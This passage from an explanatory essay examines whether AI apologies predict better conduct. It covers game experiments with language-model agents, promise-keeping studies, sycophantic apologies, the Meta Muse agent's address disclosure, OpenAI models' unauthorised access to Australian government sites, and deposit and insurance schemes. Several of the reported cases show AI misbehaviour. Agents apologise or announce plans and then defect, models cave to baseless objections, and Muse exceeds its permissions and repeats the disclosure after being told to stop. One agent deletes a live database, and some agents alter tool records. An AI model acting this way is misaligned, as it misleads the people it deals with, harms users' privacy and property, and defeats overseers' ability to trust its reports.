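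The stated reasons were no more dependable. When an agent that had exploited its partner gave "repair trust" as its reason, both sides cooperated next about 74% of the time for Claude and 23% for Mistral. Nearly half of the Mistral pairs ended in mutual defection. The agents picked a reason after deciding whether to apologise and before choosing their move, so the reason may just be a plausible label for that decision. A listener who didn't know which model had written "repair trust" would have learned little from it.

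### When the agents could pay

In the compensation experiment, an apologising agent could take on some of its partner's penalty points. No model took on any points after a round where it had cooperated. After exploiting its partner, every agent apologised, but the models differed widely in how often they took on points.

| Model | Apologies with payment | Average payment | Payer cooperated | Both cooperated |
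|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 18 | 1 |

All the Gemini agents that apologised went on to cooperate, both the 8 that paid and the 22 that did not, so an apology without payment predicted the speaker's next move just as well as one with it. Their partners still seem to have relied on the payment. They cooperated in all 8 cases with a payment and in only 4 of the 22 without one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

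Claude's payments gave no sign that it would behave better afterwards. Both agents cooperated after 3 of its 14 paid apologies, compared with 9 of its 16 unpaid ones. With so few cases, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is too little evidence to conclude that Claude pays when it intends to defect.

Mistral also paid every time both agents had defected, and the payer cooperated in 9 of those 30 cases. Its results without compensation are not a clean baseline, because the researchers accessed it through a different service in the second experiment and left its temperature, which controls how random its output is, at the default.

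### Did the points cost the models anything?

In theory, a sacrifice is informative only if it deters unreliable senders more than reliable ones. The sacrifices here may have deterred no one. The researchers showed both agents the adjusted penalties before the next move, but no later score depended on them. Unlike a student who spends 500 yen on an apology, the model that gave up five penalty points lost nothing it could have used afterwards.

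One could reply that a cost only has to influence the sender's choice, and that a model told to avoid penalties may act as if they matter. Some of the models' behaviour hints at this. One Gemini agent apologised without paying and explained, "I cannot take on extra penalty points now." The models also reserved their payments for rounds in which they had defected. But a model trained on many stories about apologies could do both because they fit the role.

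A better test would raise the price of an apology and count how many agents still buy one. In Ho's experiment, people bought far fewer apologies at 15 tokens than at 5, which shows that they cared about the tokens. Ufeoshi and colleagues let the agents choose how much to pay, so their results can't show whether a higher price would have deterred any of them.

If the points had been real, the average payment would have been large enough to deter a faker in two of the three versions. Defecting against a cooperator saves 2 penalty points in the standard and mild versions and 5 in the harsh one, so an agent that kept defecting would do worse than an honest one if it paid more than that each time. In one of the printed records, Claude paid 2 points and then defected again. With real points, a faker paying that much would break even in the standard and mild versions and come out ahead in the harsh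 one.

### Insincere, or confused about the game?

An agent that apologises and then defects may have misunderstood which move is cooperative. In some messages, Claude and Mistral describe Option A, which is defection, as the cooperative choice. After one round of mutual cooperation, Claude suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA" to reduce both penalties, although this would have raised them. In the compensation experiment, Claude apologised 13 times after rounds in which it had cooperated, and mutual defection followed every time.

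Mistral made the same suggestion more consistently. In all 30 cases where its partner had exploited it, Mistral apologised and selected the compensation option, but entered a payment of zero. An automatic classifier judged that all 30 of Mistral's explanations encouraged both sides to choose Option A. Mistral then chose Option A every time, while its partner chose Option B in 21 cases and took the maximum penalty.

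Mistral therefore did what it had literally proposed. A listener could have predicted its move from the literal proposal, but not from the talk of rebuilding trust. Ufeoshi and colleagues leave open whether such messages reflect persuasion, a misreading of the penalties or a weak link between what an agent writes and what it chooses. The victim loses 10 points in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Researchers could test for misreading by asking each agent to state the penalties for all four outcomes before it moves.

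### Informative for one model, empty for another

An apology is informative only if the speaker behaves differently when it apologises and when it doesn't. By that standard, the models that most reliably cooperated after apologising sent the least informative apologies. GPT-5.5 apologised after nearly every defection and then nearly always cooperated. Someone who knew this would expect cooperation before reading the apology, and reading it would not change that expectation. Claude broke its word more often, but its apology raised the chance of cooperation from 41% to 73%.

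Knowing which model apologised could help a listener predict cooperation more than the apology itself does. If a listener knows only that one of the four models has exploited it and apologised, and considers each equally likely, it should expect cooperation about 79% of the time, the average of the four rates. Learning the model's name would change that estimate to between 48% for Mistral and 99% for Gemini.

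Claude's apologies may also be less informative than the gap between 41% and 73% suggests, because the agents chose whether to apologise, and their earlier history could have led to both the apology and the cooperation. Suppose, with invented rates, that Claude cooperates 80% of the time after a friendly history and 35% after an unfriendly one, whether or not it apologises. If it apologises 70% of the time after a friendly history and 23% after an unfriendly one, and the two histories are equally common, it will cooperate 69% of the time when it apologises and 48% when it doesn't. But a listener who already knew the history would learn nothing more from the apology. Claude's real apologies went with more cooperation even when the agents had no earlier history, which suggests that history isn't the whole explanation, but there were few such cases.

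Alternatively, writing the apology may change the next move. The second prompt included the apology, and a language model tends to continue in keeping with the text in its prompt. The apology would then work like a weak commitment, which any change to the prompt could undo. Researchers could easily test this by deleting the apology from a random half of the second prompts. If Claude cooperated equally often without it, the apology would be only a sign of what Claude was going to do anyway.

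### What a single later move leaves out

Mutual cooperation in the next round is a demanding test that can make a good strategy look bad. Two players using contrite tit for tat would fail it every time, because the victim retaliates while the offender makes amends. Mistral's behaviour in the compensation experiment partly fit this pattern. When one side had exploited the other, the victim defected in 59 of 60 cases and the exploiter cooperated in 39 of them.

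Ordinary tit for tat would begin with the same two moves. One more round would have shown whether a pair was returning to cooperation or starting a cycle of retaliation.

The agents also had no announced last round, which gave them a reason to keep a partner's goodwill. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that some change their behaviour sharply when they know a game is ending. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a good record of keeping its word after apologising, also dropped to zero in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. An apology from Gemini may therefore be a good guide to its behaviour except in a round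 it knows is the last.

An agent's good record may not carry over when its model is upgraded. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rate rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. The OpenAI comparison uses the company's smallest models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Even so, a user who had learned to trust one version's apologies would have to test the next version separately.

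The agent receiving an apology may also be a language model. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the defection. When told in advance that the program would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round and got the higher score. It started cooperating again when told that the other player could make mistakes.

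Many apologies make the same factual claim as that sentence about mistakes, but here it came from the experimenters, who had no reason to mislead. Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 how many rounds there would be, and the standard prediction in that case is that a selfish player will defect. By contrast, when GPT-5.5 was the victim in Ufeoshi and colleagues' compensation experiment, it defected in only 2 of 60 cases. The two games are too different to show how much of the difference in defection comes from newer models and how much from the apologies and payments.

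### Do agents keep their announced plans?

Most apologies that matter to a listener at least hint at a promise. Researchers have studied plain promises by language-model agents more thoroughly than apologies, and the results depend strongly on the game.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest headline figure, with nine models departing from a public announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Rates for individual models ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the researchers, not the models, wrote these announcements, covering every possible combination of what the players might have said, including some that no sensible group would settle on. They also told each model that its goal was to maximise its payout.

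Many of the departures also did no harm. When a model could gain by breaking its announcement without hurting the group, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 38% when its gain would come at the group's expense. In a fishing game, models often caught fewer fish than they had announced, to keep the lake's fish stock from collapsing. Models seldom acknowledged a broken promise when explaining their choices, so a listener who looks for signs of guilt in those explanations would miss most cases.

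In a later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its move. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it had announced in a game where everyone's reward depended on the member who worked least, but did something else 62% of the time in a game where one player had to volunteer for an unpleasant task. Llama-4-Maverick departed from its announcements in 10% of cases in one game and 98.6% in another.

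Where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan, as they would be if the agents were faking. But the plan is itself generated text, and later prompts repeated it to the agents, which may have encouraged them to stick to it.

One of the games shows that keeping one's word is different from cooperating. Five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, they at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although their payoffs had not improved. Five Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned almost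 the maximum available to the group.

An agent that takes announcements at face value can do badly among agents that don't. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, as if those announcements were binding. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiments, each model interacted only with copies of itself, so the speaker and the listener were likely to read an apology the same way, which may not be true of agents from different companies.

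Messages can improve agents' conduct even when the sender gives up nothing to send them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), some pairs of agents exchanged one sentence before each move, while other pairs exchanged no messages. Because the researchers decided which pairs could talk, the comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than one between agents that chose to apologise and agents that didn't. Across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, agents that exchanged messages changed their move between rounds 19% of the time, compared with 64% for agents that didn't. The share of rounds in which both agents chose the cooperative move was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, depending on the game.

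The four models were small, and much of the change came from two models whose agents, without messages, tended to switch moves after every round. In one of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, 91.5% of agents did so. In the other two models, messages reduced switching by only 8 and 15 points. Steadier behaviour also doesn't show that an agent did what it had announced. But the study makes it plausible that an apology could influence the agent that writes it as well as the one that reads it.

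### Promises that nobody could keep

Language-model agents sometimes promise things they are unable to do. For example, a chatbot with no memory between conversations cannot keep the promise "I'll remember next time." In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment. They tested five models on 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and remembering an allergy.

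With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) promised something impossible, or claimed to have done it, in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%, although it also graded the replies. Even with suitable tools, all five models sometimes promised a reminder or a saved note without using the tool that would have created it.

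These were ordinary requests that involved no apologies, but an apology often ends in the same kind of promise. Anyone who knows which tools the agent has, and whether it used the right one, can tell that a commitment is empty as soon as the agent makes it. Tang and colleagues also found that telling the small models what they couldn't do nearly halved their failures when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler and failed to use it.

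### Apologies under pressure

In everyday use, chatbots often apologise because a user has objected to an answer. Such apologies may be *sycophantic*, that is, aimed at pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to scripted objections. The objections came in three strengths, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and contained no new evidence.

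The models apologised in 32.7% of replies. Replies with an apology were more likely to change the original claim in some way, but 58.7% of them still kept it, compared with 68.1% of replies without one. A user who takes "I apologise" to mean "I was wrong" will therefore usually be mistaken about what the model now claims.

Acting on an apology is good only when the speaker has done something wrong, and about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct. A model that apologised and then acted on its apology would usually have given up a correct answer. For factual questions, the best response to most of these objections would have been to keep the answer and not apologise.

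But a changed answer is not always sycophantic. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts how often models correct wrong answers as well as how often they abandon correct ones, and finds that the balance depends on how much the model can write before answering. If it has room to reason, even an objection with no content can prompt it to find a real mistake. The user can't tell from the wording of the apology which has happened.

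The models apologised more often when the user objected more strongly. Alnasser and colleagues had each model answer a question once and then raised every objection to that same answer. The models apologised after 22.5% of the mild objections and 42.4% of the strong ones.

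## Who is bound when a language model says sorry?

A promise to do better has value only if someone can keep it. The cupcake thief who left a deposit with a colleague would be back in the kitchen the next day, could decide whether to steal, and would lose the money if he did. When a language model says sorry, the same entity may not meet all three conditions. The promise could apply to a single conversation, to an agent that stores notes between conversations, to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds), or to the operator.

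| Candidate | What carries over to the next encounter | What it controls | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Nothing, unless a memory feature saves it | Its own replies, and any tools connected to it | Nothing once it closes |
| Agent with stored memory | Saved notes, settings and permissions | Actions in its user's accounts | Its place with that user |
| The model's weights | Everything from training, nothing from the chat | The tendencies of every copy | Retraining or retirement |
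| The operator | Its name, records, contracts and assets | Access, instructions and sometimes the model itself | Money, customers, permission to operate |

### Apologies for things that never happened

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked ChatGPT to apologise for advice it had never given. In one new conversation, she claimed that ChatGPT had told her the day before to trade a cow for three beans, and that her mother now thought her a fool. ChatGPT apologised to both of them, explaining that livestock prices did not support the deal and that it might have been "swayed by overly optimistic assumptions about the beans' potential". It also apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive of a start-up, and for releasing cloned tyrannosaurs in Central Park.

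ChatGPT may only have been matching the tone of these joke prompts, but Shane also tried an ordinary complaint, that it had told her to plant her radishes too late. It apologised again, gave a plausible reason (it had used timing that suits tomatoes or beans) and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future.

If a chatbot apologises as readily for invented mistakes as for real ones, by Bayes' rule its apology is no evidence that the mistake happened. There is no more reason to believe its account of the cause or any repairs it reports. In the dinosaur conversation, for example, ChatGPT said that everyone had left the park and that replacement carousels were in production.

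Shane goes a little too far in calling all such apologies meaningless. While a conversation stays open, the system feeds the earlier text back to the model with each new message, so a user who objects to the radish dates may well get better ones later in the same chat. An apology can also be accurate about the past when the model has a record of what it did, as the PocketOS agent had. But the promise about radishes ended with the chat, so Shane's next conversation would start without it, as would everyone else's.

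Anyone can repeat her test by asking a system to apologise for something it did not do. A system that declines is at least checking the accusation against something.

### An agent that remembers

Stored memory may not settle who is bound by an agent's apology. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and users can give it a name and an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He says in Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026) that he went into it "like a guinea pig". TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the start of his Threads post: "Just found out it told people my address and agreed a lowball price".

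The website Chatbots Behaving Badly gives the fullest account. Robb was selling a used keyboard for CA$15. Muse accepted an offer of $10 and sent the buyer, Usman, the street address of Robb's building. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out and did not know about Usman. Usman left at 9:38, and Robb got a negative rating.

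Robb had entered the address himself as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he had chosen "Allow Always", which he thought covered routine replies but not accepting an offer. When he later asked Muse why it had shared the address, it said it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." Muse apologised and explained what it should have done. Robb then explicitly told it to stop sharing his address and tested the instruction with friends. By his account, Muse shared the address again.

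The evidence for the second disclosure is Robb's own test. On the first, David Singleton of Meta said publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar reports Meta had consistently found Muse following instructions and asking permission correctly. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) leaves open whether Muse exceeded its permissions. If Robb's test went as he describes, that question matters less for the second disclosure, because he had already told the agent to stop.

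Muse's explanation was better than anything in Shane's experiment because Robb could compare it with the settings he had chosen, but it didn't prevent a repeat. For a stored promise to work, the system has to save it and retrieve it when it next matters, and the model has to follow it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the agent keeps the promise only 73% of the time. Robb's account doesn't show which step failed. The saved address and the "Allow Always" permission may also have still been in place and outweighed the new instruction, in which case the agent's memory contributed to the repeat.

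An agent's memory could also lose a promise about an address but keep the address. Sataua reports that turning off memory sharing between ChatGPT and a dot, one of the rival agents OpenAI sells, does not automatically delete what the dot has already received.

Usman wasted an evening and Robb got the bad rating, while Muse had nothing comparable at stake. A user can stop using the agent, but that possibility deters it only if it takes it into account when it acts. Later, a message from Robb's account apologised to Usman and offered to try another day. Usman had good reason to read it as a promise from Robb, whether Robb or Muse wrote it.

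### One model, many copies

The weights are the closest thing a language model has to a character, because they shape how every copy tends to behave. An ordinary conversation doesn't change them, so when one copy promises never to guess again, every copy remains as likely to guess as before. The promise could change the weights only if the developer later trained the model on the incident.

Shared weights are useful for prediction, though. In the earlier example, a reliable agent fails on 5% of its tasks and an unreliable one on 40%, and an apology raised a user's confidence that the agent was reliable from 50% to only 75%. If the user instead learned that other copies of the same model had failed on 1 of 20 similar tasks, that confidence should rise from 50% to about 99.9%. The tasks have to be similar because copies with different instructions or tools can behave very differently.

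A developer can retrain or retire a model that keeps failing. For this threat to work as a commitment, the prospect of retraining or retirement would have to affect how each copy works, but one copy's mistake seldom decides the outcome. If a company retires a model after 1,000 complaints, a careless deletion causes the retirement only if it draws the thousandth complaint.

A change of model can also make an agent's earlier promise a poor guide to what it will do, without the user noticing. A Muse could keep the name its user gave it, its avatar and its saved notes while Meta replaced the underlying model. The notes would still contain the promise, but the new model might follow it better or worse than the old one.

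### Is reliable conduct enough?

Magnus and colleagues argue that when a chatbot says sorry, nobody has apologised, which is a more basic problem than finding the part of the system that could keep the promise. They distinguish a *rote* apology, such as a bank's recorded message to callers on hold, from what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical* apology. Smith lists twelve features of a categorical apology, including that the speaker accepts responsibility, shares the victim's view of why the act was wrong, and resists later temptations to do it again. In their view, a chatbot's apology carries no more weight than the bank's, though it uses more words.

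Smith's list is an ideal, and many human apologies fall short of it, so Magnus and colleagues need further argument to show that chatbots cannot apologise at all. They first argue that apologising is an act performed by speaking, like a judge's passing a verdict, and that it requires the right standing and first-person attitudes. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of other people's first-person sentences. But someone who hears another person say "I am angry" learns that the other person is angry, and could repeat the words without forming any belief about themselves.

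Their other argument is moral. Apologies repair relationships, and accepting one means treating the speaker as accountable and able to make credible commitments. They argue that a chatbot can't make plans or build a long relationship, and that it often retains nothing after the user closes the window. It also tends to apologise whenever somebody complains, even when the complaint is baseless. A person who did that would at least want to smooth things over, but they don't attribute even that wish to a chatbot.

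Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised only leads people to imagine things about the chatbot. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that users can treat its factual statements as a useful pretence, because this directs attention to facts in the world. People can likewise find their way around the night sky by Orion's belt without believing in the hunter. The more an apology is adapted to the occasion, the easier it is to imagine things about the chatbot. For example, when a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man, it replied that this was "a subconscious bias on my part".

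The game theory of apology assumes the opposing view, that an apology succeeds if better conduct reliably goes with it. Someone who holds this view can answer that the chatbot is exactly what the user wants to know about. A user deciding whether to give an agent another task needs to predict how it will behave, and Claude's apologies in the prisoner's dilemma helped somewhat with that. Magnus and colleagues concede part of this, allowing that an AI could convey useful information by apologising more profusely for graver mistakes and refusing to apologise when it had made none.

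Some of their objections, such as missing memory and apologies on demand, concern faults that developers can reduce. Good conduct would not answer the argument about first-person attitudes, however. If a chatbot never repeated a mistake after apologising for it, its apologies would be excellent judged by conduct. But on Magnus and colleagues' account, they would be more like a dashboard light that reports a completed repair, which a driver can rely on but has no reason to forgive. By contrast, a remorseful friend who keeps relapsing really has apologised but is still unreliable.

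The two sides therefore disagree more about what a victim has received than about what a listener should expect. Robb can look at Muse's record to decide whether it should sell his next keyboard. Usman, who stood outside with his family, might also want someone to acknowledge having wronged him. If Magnus and colleagues are right, Muse cannot do that. They advise designers to make clear to users who is responsible when a chatbot fails.

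### When the company apologises

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised to Australia in its own name. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that in June, during internal training and evaluation, the company's models accessed government websites in ways nobody had authorised, and that the company should have responded better.

Tilo (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches*, reports that OpenAI identified the access in mid-August, informed two agencies on 10 September and another on 18 September, then contacted a fourth, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, on 24 September. In the week before the apology, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public and criticised the delay.

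A company is a much better candidate for making a commitment than a conversation or a set of weights. OpenAI can change how it trains and tests its models, and it has a great deal to lose. In a letter dated 3 August, the Attorneys General of 15 US states wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about an experimental model that had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. Australian legislators could also question the company in public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before them in Sydney on 6 October, where OpenAI conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman was absent and that Kwon said the company had introduced measures to prevent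 a repeat.

Having something to lose doesn't make a company's apology informative about whether it will change. By 28 September the breaches were public, and a company with no intention of changing would have had the same reason to apologize. OpenAI's specific promises are better evidence, to the extent that outsiders can check them.

| What OpenAI undertook | Who could tell whether it happened |
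|---|---|
| To notify any further affected agencies promptly | The agencies, once they know when OpenAI found out |
| To give the affected agencies dedicated support | The agencies |
| To set up a taskforce that draws on independent Australian expertise | Anyone can see whether it exists, but its influence is harder to see |
| To offer credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence | The recipients |
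| To "do better in the future" | Nobody, without a more specific test |

A company that sets its own disclosure thresholds can keep the promise to notify agencies and still disclose little. OpenAI told the Institute of Health and Welfare about its incident, but said that the incident had not met OpenAI's thresholds. The credits come closest to compensation, but they have the same weakness as Uber's coupon. If recipients spend them on OpenAI's products, they cost the company less than their face value and may win it customers.

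OpenAI both built and ran the models. Often several companies divide these roles, and each can promise only what it controls. PocketOS, for example, could have promised its customers that it would keep agents away from the live database, but not that it would retrain Claude.

### When an agent's words have legal force

Courts have begun to decide whether a company must stand by what its chatbot writes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal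 rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which does not depend on what the chatbot meant or felt. A company is liable for it if it owes the customer a duty of care and carelessly gives them false or misleading information, and if the customer reasonably relies on that information and suffers a loss as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

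Most apologies would give a customer little to claim under these rules because, like "I'm sorry, I'll be more careful," they contain nothing definite to rely on. An apology such as "I'm sorry, send this form within 90 days and we'll refund the difference" does contain a definite promise. Some legislatures have made it legally safe to express regret. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 stops courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. It extends to apologies made on someone's behalf, which might include a chatbot's, but it does not cancel a promise to pay.

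The legal risk may still be too small to change a company's behaviour. The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and few customers will bring a case over a few hundred dollars. If one in 100 misled customers brought a case and won the same sum as Moffatt, the company would lose an average of about $8 for each customer its chatbot misled.

An agent can commit its user as well as its operator. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software acting for the parties can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act also recognises contracts formed through an electronic agent. When Muse accepted $10 for the keyboard, it may have committed Robb to sell at that price, depending on what he had authorised by choosing "Allow Always".

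Since Moffatt, courts have ruled both for and against companies whose chatbots made false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The court reasoned in part that a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings about errors would not have taken the output as fact. The same year, a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim about a campaign group. The court treated the post as the company's own statement.

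Both cases concerned defamation, and the law on promises is different. But the Georgia court's reasoning could also apply to promises, because a customer who has read a clear warning not to rely on an agent will find it harder to show that relying on its promise was reasonable. The warning also matters to a listener deciding whether to believe the promise, because if the operator will not take responsibility for what its agent says, only the agent's own record supports the promise.

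## Can penalties, deposits and reputation make an AI's apology binding?

An operator that wants people to believe its agent's promises can put something of its own at stake. It can compensate the victim immediately, put down a deposit that it loses if the agent repeats the offence, agree to a penalty, or accept a public record tied to a lasting identifier.

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who judges a breach | How the agent's conduct comes to respond |
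|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation paid at once | Usually the operator | The operator and the victim, who have to agree on the harm | Only if the operator expects to pay again next time |
| Deposit | Whoever lodged the money | A third party, often with a log to check | The operator restricts, supervises or replaces the agent to keep the money |
| Agreed penalty | Whoever signed, if someone can make them pay | A court, an arbitrator or a platform | As with a deposit, but less strongly if the operator may escape payment |
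| Public record | The owner of the identifier, in lost business | Customers and other observers | The owner protects the record, unless a new name is cheaper |

Compensation deals mainly with the past. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the customer depended on the chief executive's goodwill. They add that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in mid-2025 cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm that spends $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, regardless of how much damage the agent did.

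### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose that repeating the offence would gain the operator *g*, perhaps by saving it the cost of supervising the agent. Someone detects the repetition with probability *q*, and the operator then loses both the deposit *D* and its relationship with the user, worth *V*. The deposit deters repetition if

*q* × (*D* + *V*) ≥ *g*, which means *D* ≥ *g*/*q* − *V*

With *g* = 100, *q* = 0.25 and *V* = 120, the deposit must be at least 400 − 120 = 280. Without a deposit, the operator would gain 100 by repeating the offence and lose only 30 on average.

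A reliable agent will sometimes lose the deposit too. Suppose it has an accident in 2% of periods and its user detects a quarter of these. If false accusations cost it the deposit in another 1% of periods, its operator loses the deposit in 1.5% of periods, which costs 4.2 per period on average. Losing the relationship equally often costs another 1.8 per period. Two-thirds of these losses come from false accusations.

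Better detection makes a much smaller deposit sufficient. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Chance of detection | Smallest sufficient deposit | Reliable agent's average loss of deposit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 880 | 10.6 |
| 25% | 280 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 80 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.1 |

### What is already running

Agents can already make payments and collect ratings, but most of the arrangements that would penalize them for breaking a promise are prototypes or proposals. x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as it requests it, launched in May 2025 (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, *Tempting the Agent*, 2026). ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 with one registry for identities and another for ratings. A third registry would hold independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless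 Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed live version by mid-May.

Under ERC-8183, a standard for agents proposed in February 2026, the client pays in advance into escrow, where a third party holds the money until an evaluator approves the work. A provider that fails loses its fee. The fee then acts as a deposit, but it may be far smaller than the damage an agent can do. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) therefore proposes that providers also post collateral when a job involves moving the client's money, and that clients could buy extra cover from an underwriter. It compares this to a building contractor's performance bond.

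### Who decides that the agent broke its promise?

Hua and colleagues built a working prototype of a deposit scheme they call verifiable agent insurance. The provider writes each promise as a rule that a program can check, such as a list of people the agent may email. It then locks money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules. As the agent works, other software logs every action and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log, so the user can prove it if anyone later changes the log.

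A user who finds a breach files a claim and posts a bond. An independent verifier checks the log against the fingerprints and applies the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that fails to produce a matching log within three days loses automatically. The agent's own account does not count as evidence, which is wise because agents sometimes tamper with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that agents in one hacking incident had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

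The team settled 16 test claims on a live blockchain, then applied its rules to logs from three sets of test tasks. The rules caught a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to an estimated 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. The rules wrongly flagged 7.4% of the runs without violations. They caught more than 90% of successful attacks by outsiders, but only 16% to 19% of runs in which customer-service agents broke their policies, or about 60% with structured permission records.

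These rates apply only after a user has noticed a possible breach and filed a claim. If users notice three in ten breaches and the verifier confirms eight in ten of those, the overall chance of detection is 24%, close to the chance used to calculate the deposit of 280.

The scheme also covers only what a program can check, so it could not back a vague promise to be more careful.

### Invented and provoked breaches

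The bond discourages users from inventing breaches to collect the payout. A user who files a claim about a randomly chosen clean run would win 7.4% of the time, so the bond must exceed about 8% of the payout (0.074/0.926) to make such claims unprofitable. But users can choose which runs to complain about. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The rule flagged the email because her address was not on the approved list. A user who knew the rule could make that request on purpose and collect the payout.

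Hua and colleagues accept claims from users who deliberately provoked the agent, because they think an agent should keep to its policy whatever a user tells it. This is reasonable for a promise never to delete a database, but less so for the email to the wife, where the agent did what its user wanted. The provider can also cheat if it finds a reliable way to trigger a breach, by doing so in its own sessions and paying the deposit back to itself before real victims claim it.

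*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype called Recourse that limits what a victim can gain. If an agent deletes too many records, for example, the system first restores a backup, and the deposit pays only for the damage that remains. The system can settle a claim automatically only if the evidence comes from the infrastructure provider or from data that anyone can check. A victim's own estimate goes to an arbitrator.

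Anyone may dispute an automatic claim by posting a bond. If both sides post equal bonds and checking costs little, anyone who is more than 50% sure that the claim is false can expect to profit by disputing it. People may be unwilling to check small claims, so some false ones will succeed.

Recourse runs on a blockchain test network. In simulated database failures, it reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did exactly as well, so the blockchain matters only if the two sides cannot agree on someone to hold the money.

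Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude data leaks and irreversible transfers from their scheme because nobody can repair them or cap the loss in advance, so it would not cover Muse's disclosure of Matt Robb's address. Hua and colleagues' scheme could pay a fixed sum for such a leak, but a buyer who had read the address would still know it.

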